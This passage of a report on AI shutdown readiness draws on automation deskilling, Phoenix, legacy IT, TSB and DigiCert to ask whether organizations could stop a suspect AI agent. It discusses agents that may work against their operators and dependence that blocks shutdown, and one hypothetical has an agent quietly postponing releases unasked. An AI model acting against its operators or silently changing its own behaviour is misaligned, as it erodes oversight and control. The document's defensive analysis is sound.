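The best-known account of the loss of skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. As the machine becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice at taking over.

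An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. The expert also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong by the time they take over.

Payroll clerks don't need that kind of fine timing, but they do need knowledge, which much of the paper is about. People remember best what they use often. They also need to know the current state of the process, so operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A clerk called in at 1 p.m. on Thursday may remember how to calculate overtime but not know who worked any this week.

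Monitoring an agent doesn't preserve the skills needed to take over from it, and people are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk who approves the agent's payments every week may therefore be unable to prepare them without it.

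The first automated plants had a temporary advantage because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand. An organization that has just installed an agent is in the same position. Its fallback may seem sound for years but depend on a few people who did the job before the agent, and disappear when they retire.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that seemed unrealistic, giving them a simulator to practice on. The clerks' weekly practice calculations, described earlier, are a version of this. Written procedures were not enough, because they can't cover every fault and somebody has to fill the gaps. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster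 and more reliable but the same problems persisted. It relied on published or reported cases, so it doesn't show how common those problems were.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medicine has the most direct measurements of what happens when AI help goes away. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

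The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one fell by 31% (95% confidence interval, 11% to 47%). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

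It would be surprising if three months of AI assistance had undone that much experience, and the study can't show that it did. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes that winter could have affected the results. The workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients off their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centers with the best initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck.

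Doctors also did worse than expected with the software on. In the later period they found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although randomized trials had led people to expect an increase. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed in ways the adjustment missed, or the software made doctors less attentive even while it was helping them. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards inattention, suggesting that people who expect help become less motivated and less focused. If so, doctors might quickly recover much of what they lost once they know that the help is not coming back. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

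The review *Augmentation or erosion* found only this study when it searched for direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills. A Norwegian trial has since tested the question in a way closer to switching off an agent. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

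| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, before adjustment for differences between patients. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The trial provides weaker evidence about beginners, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

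The two colonoscopy studies give only weak evidence that people quickly lose a skill they keep using with AI's help. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban supports the same conclusion for programmers, though they had had ChatGPT for only about four months. But all these people were still doing the work. The Norwegian doctors held the instrument throughout, whereas a clerk whose firm has a payroll agent may go two years without calculating anyone's wages. Bainbridge's operators are a better comparison for that clerk, whose loss of skill is probably larger than either colonoscopy study could detect.

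### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government's Phoenix payroll system shows what can happen when an organization cuts its experts before it knows that the new software works. Phoenix was commercial payroll software that IBM helped customize, and it replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Phoenix was not an AI agent, and nobody suspected it of misbehaving on purpose.

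The old system relied heavily on manual work by pay advisers, specialists who entered changes and corrected errors. The government planned to save C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer of them. Between 2012 and early 2016, it eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many of the experienced advisers did not move there, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

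Before the move, an adviser handled the pay of 184 employees on average. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, expected this to rise to 200 at Miramichi and then to 400 with Phoenix, which would have been just enough for 460 advisers to handle the 184,000 employees in those departments. By July 2015 it knew that the actual average was about 150, largely because so many of the advisers were new. At that rate, they could handle 69,000 employees. They already had 92,000, and the department then gave them the other 92,000.

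Phoenix was not ready either. IBM had estimated that it would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million, so the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions. One of these functions handled retroactive pay, such as the extra money owed to someone who has been filling in for a manager. The executives also cancelled the only pilot in June 2015. The consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside the new one, but the executives did not consider its report before the launch.

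The contingency plan was finished less than two weeks beforehand, and nobody tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

On 29 January 2016, before Phoenix had paid anyone, officials told a meeting of more than 30 senior civil servants that the system still had over 100 known defects, but that staff had manual ways around them. They also listed the risks of delay, including that the government lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running. The job cuts had become a reason to press ahead with a system that needed more manual work than planned, and so more of the pay advisers the government had just let go. This is the clearest case in the evidence of dependence making a doubtful system harder to stop.

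All 101 departments and agencies moved to Phoenix between 24 February and 21 April 2016. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found that the department took four months to recognize that the pay problems were serious. In the 46 departments that relied on Miramichi, outstanding pay requests rose from about 95,600 before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. Across the government, 51% of employees had an error in their pay in April 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. Some were underpaid and others overpaid, and the uncorrected errors totalled more than C$520 million.

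The department opened temporary pay offices with extra advisers, and later began hiring more at Miramichi. The backlog kept growing, partly because extra people couldn't work around the software. Entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. Statistics Canada avoided some of these problems by keeping an existing system to pay its temporary staff for the 2016 census.

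It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the staff cuts. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official blamed poor decisions about the software, the elimination of 700 pay positions and the "loss of critical capacity and expertise". The 700 figure is probably the net loss, since 1,200 posts became 460. But the other 55 departments and agencies had kept their own advisers, about 800 in all, and the two that the auditors examined also struggled to get accurate information into Phoenix on time. Experienced advisers would have corrected more of the errors, but they would not have fixed Phoenix itself.

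Ten years later, the government was still working through the backlog. On 30 September 2025 it stood at 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 employees, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*. That was about half its peak, but two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The government had hired more advisers and was using AI on the pay problems, according to infonews.ca's *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*.

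Planning for the replacement, Dayforce, should last until June 2027. The government had meant to finish the move by 2034, but in January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid running two pay systems at once for so long. Its preliminary cost estimate of more than C$4.2 billion covers personnel systems as well as pay but leaves out some of the departments' costs of moving. The Auditor General warned that old errors could carry over into the new system if staff don't clear the backlog first. The full cost of Phoenix may become harder to establish because the Treasury Board has recommended ending public reporting of its costs. The civil servants' union, PSAC, opposes that recommendation in *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*.

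### Bringing people back

Some companies have reversed their cuts much sooner. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

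Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed planned job cuts even faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed, apologized, and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

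Both companies found the people they wanted, so organizations can restore lost headcount, at least for work that many people can learn. The bank reversed its cuts easily because it acted within weeks, while the employees still knew the job and most still had it, whereas Klarna had to recruit. But the AI kept answering customers in the meantime, so neither company had to replace it immediately. An organization that switches off a suspect agent has to find people while the work piles up.

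### How long rebuilding takes

The times below are rough estimates for a firm with 500 employees, a weekly payroll and a few clerks.

| What the firm has lost | What it has to do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, among clerks who used to do the work | Run one or two payrolls by hand, with checking | 1–2 weeks |
| The clerks themselves | Recruit and train new ones | 3–6 months |
| An up-to-date procedure, though the pay rules are on file | Rewrite it and try it out | 1–2 weeks |
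| Any record of the rules the agent follows | Work them out from contracts and old payslips | 1–3 months |

The second row can be checked against Phoenix. The department finished hiring at Miramichi in January 2015. Six months later, each adviser there was handling pay for 18% fewer employees than advisers had before the move. Government pay is unusually complicated, with more than 80,000 rules, so an ordinary employer should do better. Even so, newly hired clerks are unlikely to match the old ones within a few weeks.

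Phoenix also shows how slow it can be to recover a lost understanding of the rules. The system had about 200 custom programs to handle the pay rules and exchange data with personnel systems. The department started examining them for sources of error in March 2017 and had analyzed six by the end of June. At that pace, all 200 would have taken about 11 years. A small firm's agent might follow only a few dozen rules, but some may be exceptions that a manager once typed into a chat window and nobody else knows about.

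A firm that has lost both its payroll clerks and its payroll rules can recruit new clerks while someone reconstructs the rules, but it can't train them properly until the rules are finished. Its payroll might therefore not be reliable again for four or five months. In the meantime, it could repeat old paychecks, as many Kronos customers did.

These times weaken the case for keeping a suspect agent running while an organization prepares to stop it. In the earlier example, keeping a certainly unsafe agent running made sense only if the preparation took less than 36 hours, and every time in the table is longer. A firm that has lost the staff who could do the work can use the waiting period to call in a supplier already on standby, but not to rebuild its own ability to do the work. It has to rebuild that ability before it has any reason to distrust the agent.

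People don't always have to match the agent, though. Some Pentagon staff went back to spreadsheets when they lost Claude in 2026. Correcting last week's payments also takes much less skill than calculating everyone's pay from scratch.

### What surveys of readiness measured

Surveys suggest that many organizations are unprepared even to stop their AI systems, although the surveys' sponsors all have something to sell. ISACA (2026), a professional association that offers AI courses and credentials, polled more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. According to ISACA's later summary, only 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and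 tested it regularly.

The 56% figure measures what respondents knew, and some of them probably work in organizations where a colleague could halt the system in five minutes. But their jobs involve controlling technology, so if they don't know, the payroll manager probably doesn't either. The 12% figure matters more, because a process they have never heard of is unlikely to work well in an emergency.

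The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) overstates the survey results it is based on. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and the headline adds the two figures together. Because the question asked only for the weakest area, banks in the 38% may have excellent kill switches, and those in the 34% may have poor ones rather than none.

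The figures from Kiteworks, a data-security company, are the hardest to assess. Its security chief, Frank Balonis, wrote in TechInformed that six in ten organizations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and that 55% could not isolate an AI system from the wider network. Between 56% and 59% had controls for monitoring their agents, while 37% to 40% had controls for stopping or containing them. The article gives no sample size, and Balonis recommends the sort of controls that Kiteworks sells. The gap between monitoring and stopping is believable, but the article is weak evidence for the exact percentages.

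These figures measure whether an organization can stop its AI, not whether anyone could then do the work. A bank could be among the 32% that expect to halt a system within an hour and still have nobody to process loan applications the next morning. It could check for this problem by rehearsing work without the system, but according to ISACA's figures, few organizations regularly test even the shutdown.

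## How hard it is to disentangle a system from what relies on it

A firm may be unable to do without its payroll agent even if it has clerks ready to run payroll by hand. The accounting software may get its wage totals from the agent, and the pension provider may accept only files in the agent's format. If the agent stops, the clerks can still pay employees, but there will be errors in the accounts and pensions.

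The longest record of this problem comes from legacy systems, which are old systems still in use because important work relies on them. Retiring one can take years, even though switching it off takes only a moment, because the organization has to find and move everything that relies on it.

### How systems become entangled

Some connections are undocumented. Suppose an analyst notices that the payroll agent saves a staffing summary in a shared folder every night, and writes a short program to read it. The analyst leaves, but the program keeps running, and nobody responsible for the agent knows the program exists. Google's experimental servers became critical to other teams in much the same way.

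Programmers also hard-code credentials, which means typing a password or key directly into a program that has to log in to another. This is the quickest way to connect the two, but to change the key, somebody has to find and edit every program that contains it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports at least one exposed credential in 32% of organizations' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells software that finds such credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

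Other systems also come to depend on an agent's data formats. If the payroll agent writes 3 April as 03/04, the pension provider's software will read the day first. If a replacement agent put the month first, that software would read 3 April as 4 March, and it would show no error because both are real dates.

Business rules that exist only in the system are the hardest to move. For example, a firm may have settled a dispute ten years ago by paying night staff at one warehouse for an extra half hour. If the manager who agreed to it has retired and the only remaining record is a line of code, the people building the replacement will probably not learn of the rule until the night staff complain about missing pay.

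### One key, several jobs

Suppose the deployment agent from the earlier examples logs in with a key that an engineer created years ago for an older release program. Other engineers have since used the key for their own jobs because it already worked. When the firm revokes the key to stop the agent, those jobs lose access too.

| When | What stops | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10 p.m. | The deployment agent | The engineers, at once |
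| 12:15 p.m. | The screen that shows errors in the live service | The engineers, when they next look at it |
| 2 a.m. | The nightly backup | Possibly nobody, until someone needs the backup |
| Last day of the month | Invoices to customers | The finance department |

None of these other jobs involves releasing code. The engineers lose their view of the live service during an incident, and the finance department may not connect its missing invoices with a key that somebody revoked two weeks earlier.

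When an agent shares a key with other jobs, the safe way to cut it off is to give each job its own key, check that it works, and then revoke the shared one. If 12 jobs share the key and each takes half an hour to find and change, this takes six hours, during which the agent can still use the old key. If the agent had been given its own key from the start, engineers could have revoked it in five minutes without affecting anything else. As a compromise, administrators of some systems can remove the shared key's permission to release code but leave its permission to read the database, so that a backup job keeps running.

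### Replacing every key at once

In January 2023, thousands of engineers had to deal with this problem in a hurry. CircleCI runs a service that tests and releases its customers' code, so it stores credentials for many of their other systems. On 16 December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session, and six days later the thieves copied customers' stored keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the thieves also took the encryption keys from a running program. On 4 January, CircleCI advised all its customers to replace every credential they had stored there.

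CircleCI could replace some of the stored credentials for its customers. It took less than four hours to replace the tokens that connect to Bitbucket, a service for storing code, but a week to replace those that connect to GitHub, partly because GitHub limits how fast other programs can make such requests. Customers had to replace the rest themselves, and many first had to find out what they had stored. CircleCI released a script that listed their stored credentials.

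The UK's Ministry of Justice used CircleCI to release software to its cloud platform. Its engineers found that teams had shared accounts between separate parts of the platform, which exposed more than they had first thought. They couldn't tell which credentials were at risk, so they decided to replace all of them, in five phases. According to the ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023), the repair took 673 hours, or about four weeks. The ministry knew that thieves had taken keys from CircleCI, and an organization that only suspected a problem with its agent would find four weeks of this work much harder to justify.

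Many organizations never replace a leaked credential. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working then. Over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year before, so fewer than one in ten of those that still worked at the start of 2025 stopped working during the year. GitGuardian thinks teams fear causing an outage. The shared key described above makes this plausible, but the test can't establish why the credentials were left active. Some owners probably never learned of the leak, and others may have abandoned the project and forgotten the key.

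### Decades-old government systems

Replacing credentials takes weeks, but moving formats and rules can take decades. The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to replace, and they named 69. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 that GAO judged most in need of replacement, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses.

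A similar GAO list from 2019 had ten systems that together cost about $337 million a year to run. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of them. The three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems*. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to need about ten more years for its system, and the Department of Homeland Security had not set a date. GAO picked these systems because they were old, risky and important, so most software should be easier to replace.

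Agencies pay more attention to the new system than to retiring the old one. Only three of the 11 had a complete plan for what would happen to the old system. An inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had identified 107 of its 334 legacy systems as candidates for retirement but had decommissioning plans for only two, according to ExecutiveGov's *IG Report Highlights Lack of Plans for Replacing Legacy Systems at IRS*. If nobody turns the old system off, the agency ends up maintaining two, as GAO director Kevin Walsh explains in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

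Officials often don't know what a replacement will cost. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* matches GAO's descriptions of unnamed systems to particular IRS systems, including the Business Master File, which costs $332 million a year to run. The IRS estimated in 2024 that modernizing it would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment that assumed a larger and more complex job put the figure at $1.25 billion. For another system, which staff use to look up and correct taxpayers' accounts, the IRS needs $72 million just to investigate, build prototypes and write a plan.

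### The Individual Master File

The best-known of these systems is the IRS's Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s and is the authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts. Virtually every other IRS system depends on its output, directly or indirectly, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Some also send data back. More than 60,000 employees use one of these every day to work on taxpayers' accounts, and it posts their updates to the file. A replacement therefore has to supply everything other systems read and accept everything they send.

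The IRS abandoned one attempt to replace the file in 2009 and began another the same year. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion on the new attempt. A major milestone planned for 2014 had slipped to 2023. The IRS had planned to finish the replacement by 2030, but GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* reported in January 2023 that it no longer had a completion date, because it had suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to higher priorities. By September 2024 the target was fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernization programs again to reconsider its priorities.

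The file's software is a series of programs, called runs, that process tax data in sequence. Many are in assembly language, which GAO described in 2016 as typically tied to the hardware it was written for. According to the *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, the IRS has nevertheless converted several runs to Java, a modern language, and put them into use, and AI tools helped improve the new code. A new processing engine has also been working since mid-2025. Engineers are still extracting rules from the old programs to build into the new ones. Hardly any recent recruits know the old languages, and many of the employees who do are old enough to retire.

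The IRS has therefore taken 17 years partly because the job is hard and partly because the agency kept stopping work on it. The technical work alone might have taken much less time. But an organization with a working system will often find something more urgent to do than replace it, and nothing about AI agents makes that less likely. The engineering view depends on organizations paying to disentangle an agent before anything goes wrong, but the IRS put the work off despite decades of warning and a budget in the billions.

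### How engineers retire a system

The work begins with an inventory of everything that uses the old system. Engineers search the code for its name and keys, read its connection logs, and ask other teams. The logs have to cover a long enough period, because a week would miss the month-end invoices in the example above, and even 11 months might miss the annual tax forms. Each connection then needs an owner who will agree to move it.

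Engineers may then run the old and new systems in parallel. Both receive the same data, but only the old system's results are used, and staff investigate every difference. For the deployment agent, a replacement could decide whether it would release each change while the existing agent still handled the releases. This is a good way to find forgotten rules, though it means paying for both systems. The old system also keeps control, so an organization that suspects its agent should reverse the roles. People or another system would release the code, and the suspect agent would have read-only access and record what it would have done.

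In a gradual replacement, engineers move one kind of work at a time. A switch in front of both systems sends, say, small website changes to the new agent and everything else to the old one. If the new agent makes mistakes, engineers can send that work back to the old one. The IRS is also replacing the Master File's runs in stages, because it can't stop collecting taxes in the meantime. John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared this to fixing a plane in flight, in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

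The timing of each switch also matters. The IRS began testing its new engine in May 2024 but decided not to rely on it until after the 2025 tax season. The delay would cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024), but a mid-season failure could have delayed refunds to millions of people.

Short, announced outages, like the ones Google planned for Chubby, reveal connections that the inventory missed. The owners start with an hour and then try a day. If that goes well, they try a week that includes the end of a month.

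Finally, engineers can switch a system off without knowing exactly who still uses it and wait to see who complains. This is crude, but sometimes it is the only way to find the remaining users. It is safe only if the engineers can turn the system back on quickly and a few hours without it would do no serious harm. It also misses silent failures, such as the nightly backup not running, because nobody notices them and complains.

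Outside users need more notice before a system shuts down. In August 2026 the IRS reminded businesses that it was about to retire FIRE, the system they use to file forms reporting payments to other people. *Information return e-file system transitioning to a new platform* (2026) set 1 November as the last day for test filings and told users they would need FIRE's replacement for the 2027 filing season. The IRS chose a quiet time of year, and the replacement was ready before the old system closed.

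### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, went wrong by doing nearly everything at once when it moved to a new computer platform. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers, and its contract let it stay until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which was taking it over, wanted TSB on a version of its own platform by the end of 2017. TSB aimed for that November, a date it later admitted was "based on very little information", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). When the project fell behind, TSB publicly promised to move in early 2018. Its board didn't approve a new plan until almost a month after that promise.

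The project fell behind again, and TSB cut back its testing to save time. The new platform used two data centers that worked together, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both under a heavy load but agreed when its supplier proposed testing only one. The staff who agreed to this considered it a technical matter, so they neither recorded the decision nor told the board. The final test report arrived the afternoon before the board met to approve the move.

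TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018 and could not reverse the move. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the failures came from errors in how the two data centers worked together, which a test that was not run might have revealed. TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined it £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

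The law firm Slaughter and May investigated the failure and concluded that TSB had given too little thought to the risks of moving nearly everyone in one go, as Tech Monitor reports. If TSB had moved 1% of its customers first, about 52,000 people would have encountered the early faults instead of millions. A small first group would not have revealed every problem, because some appeared only when many people used the platform at once. Moving in stages also helps only if someone acts on the problems it reveals. Several functions that TSB had introduced early caused outages or slow repairs, but the bank expected the platform to improve before the main move.

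TSB rushed to leave a working system that it could have kept for another six years. An organization with a suspect agent has a better reason to hurry, but only to stop the agent. It can take its time over the replacement if a fallback handles the work in the meantime. The deployment agent's engineers could release urgent fixes by hand for a month while they tested a new agent on routine changes. Without a manual route, they might rush the new agent into service, as TSB did with its platform.

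### How AI agents differ from old software

Credentials are at least as big a problem for AI agents as for old software. Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials exposed in the protocol's configuration files, including keys to databases. An agent can also add connections by itself. A deployment agent that can write programs and schedule jobs may create dozens in a month, so an inventory of what relies on it soon goes out of date.

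The rules an agent follows are harder to recover than those in old code. The Master File's programs are hard to read, but they contain every rule the system applies, and an engineer with enough time can extract them. An agent's behavior comes partly from its written instructions and partly from its model, its stored notes and whatever it has just read. Suppose the deployment agent has noted that releases on the last day of the month disrupt invoicing, and has started to postpone them without being asked. Nobody may know about this until a replacement agent releases something on the 31st.

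Engineers can look for such habits by running the replacement on past cases and comparing its decisions with the old agent's. Common habits will show up quickly. But if a habit affects one release in 1,000, a test on 500 past releases has only about a 39% chance of including an example. The comparison also treats the old agent's decisions as the standard, which makes little sense for the kind of decision that made people distrust it.

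Written instructions are easier to move than code. The IRS has to translate assembly language into Java step by step, but a firm can give a page of English instructions to another company's model the same day. The two models may still interpret the instructions differently. If told to "release only minor changes without approval", they may classify different changes as minor, and the firm may have grown used to how the old model does it. If the old agent wrote some of the instructions, someone also has to check them first, or the new agent may repeat any mistakes in them.

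Most agents are also only a few years old, so fewer systems have come to depend on them than on the Master File. Engineers can now use AI to search code for connections and translate old programs, which should make disentangling much faster than it was for the IRS in 2009. But a firm can still see how a new payroll agent handles a real year-end only once a year, and outside approval can take longer than the technical work, as the Pentagon found when it had to recertify military systems after dropping Claude.

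The most important difference between a legacy system and a suspected agent is that an organization can usually leave the legacy system running while it builds a replacement. The IRS considers the Master File old and risky but doesn't suspect it of working against the agency, so each delay has cost money without creating an emergency. An organization that suspects its agent has much less time, although some organizations have kept using a system for years after its faults became known, as Britain's Post Office did with its Horizon accounting software.

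## What organizations do when a critical system proves unfit

An organization that only suspects a system is unfit may hope that an inquiry will clear it. Once the fault is established, the main reason left to keep the system is the disruption and expense of stopping it. Canada, for example, was still paying its civil servants through the Phoenix pay system ten years after the errors appeared. Decisions made at this stage show most directly whether a system can become too critical to switch off.

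### DigiCert's missing underscore

A web certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, sell or give certificates to website owners and revoke them if something is wrong. Many programs then refuse to connect to the site until its owner installs a new certificate, so revoking one can have much the same effect as switching off the site. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust, and website owners have little reason to use an issuer that browsers don't trust.

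Issuers and browser makers agree on the rules in an association called the CA/Browser Forum. Until 2018, issuers had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 problems. The forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline to five days for problems that posed no immediate threat. The 24-hour limit still applies to serious problems, such as doubt about whether a customer controls the website's domain name.

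DigiCert, one of the largest certificate issuers, found a serious problem in July 2024. Customers can prove that they control a domain by adding a random code to its public records, where DigiCert looks it up. In one version of this check, the code has to begin with an underscore so that it can never match the name of a real site. DigiCert had been leaving out some of the underscores since an overhaul of its software that began in 2019. The odds of an accidental match were practically negligible because each code contained at least 150 random bits, according to DigiCert (2024). But the rule requiring revocation within 24 hours had no exception for low risk, and DigiCert told customers that it could not permit any delay. It had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

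Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, gives the main events in UTC.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert publicly reports the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It warns customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids it to revoke that customer's certificates |
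| 30 July, 19:52 | It postpones the deadline for all customers to 3 August |
| 1 August | It gives up trying to decide who really needs the extra time |
| 3 August, 19:30 | The new deadline passes and it revokes the remaining certificates |

In the hours before the original deadline, customers that ran critical services told DigiCert that they could not replace their certificates in time. DigiCert consulted the browser makers, and Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. DigiCert also had reason to fear revoking the certificates late, because Chrome had announced a month earlier that it would stop trusting another issuer, Entrust. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that many of Entrust's failures had involved late revocations.

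Alegeus, the customer that went to court, runs websites where employees manage their health benefits. It sued DigiCert for breach of contract and asked for an order postponing the revocation by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Slides from the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarize Alegeus's argument that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and harm millions of consumers, that a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, and that the original mistake was DigiCert's.

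The judge granted the order before DigiCert could respond. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but it had to obey the order. Nobody at that stage represented the website visitors an impostor would deceive. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and the two companies then jointly asked the court to lift the order, which it did on 3 August.

The order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert gave everyone more time. It had intended to refuse every request for a delay, so it had kept no record of which customers had a good reason. Once it allowed exceptions, which were meant for critical services, customers began claiming them in large numbers, and reviewing the claims overwhelmed its staff. The most common reason was "not enough time". Some customers had mistaken the emailed warning for a scam, and most still replaced certificates by hand.

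Considering only the harms and benefits, the delay was probably right. The fault was certain, but the likely harm from it was close to zero. Revocation also became less disruptive each day as customers installed new certificates. The payroll firm in the earlier example did better to prepare before stopping its agent under the same conditions. DigiCert also set a final date and kept to it.

However, the same customers would have been just as slow if someone had stolen the private keys behind their certificates, when a five-day delay could have been disastrous. DigiCert was slow too. Someone had asked about the random codes several weeks before the announcement, but the company's first investigation found nothing wrong. Revoking the certificates took several weeks from that first question, and the argument over the deadline accounted for only four days of that time.

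### New rules and the next three tests

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, at first accepted exceptional delays as a practical necessity for the time being, but wanted to phase them out (Wilson, *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation*, September 2024). It doubted that listing critical sites in advance would help, because many sites would ask to be on the list.

Mozilla's next policy took effect in March 2025 and, according to Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices*, grants no exceptions to the revocation deadlines. Issuers must warn customers not to use public certificates in systems that cannot tolerate prompt revocation, and their contracts must require customers to cooperate. They must also maintain a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates, test it regularly and have an outsider assess it. In the discussion *MRSP 3.0*, one issuer objected to proposed test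 revocations because its contracts did not allow it to revoke a working certificate just for practice. An organization that wants to rehearse stopping an AI agent might meet the same objection from the customers the agent serves.

The wider industry soon adopted the planning requirement. Twenty-nine issuers voted for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), and one, Entrust, abstained. Every issuer must now test its plan once a year. In 2026 Mozilla aligned its own planning rules with the forum's, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026).

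Shorter certificate lifetimes may matter more. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) is cutting the maximum from 398 days to 47, in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. A website owner who could once replace a certificate about once a year will have to do it about eight times a year, which is hard to keep up by hand. Like Google's planned outages of Chubby, this turns a rare emergency procedure into routine work.

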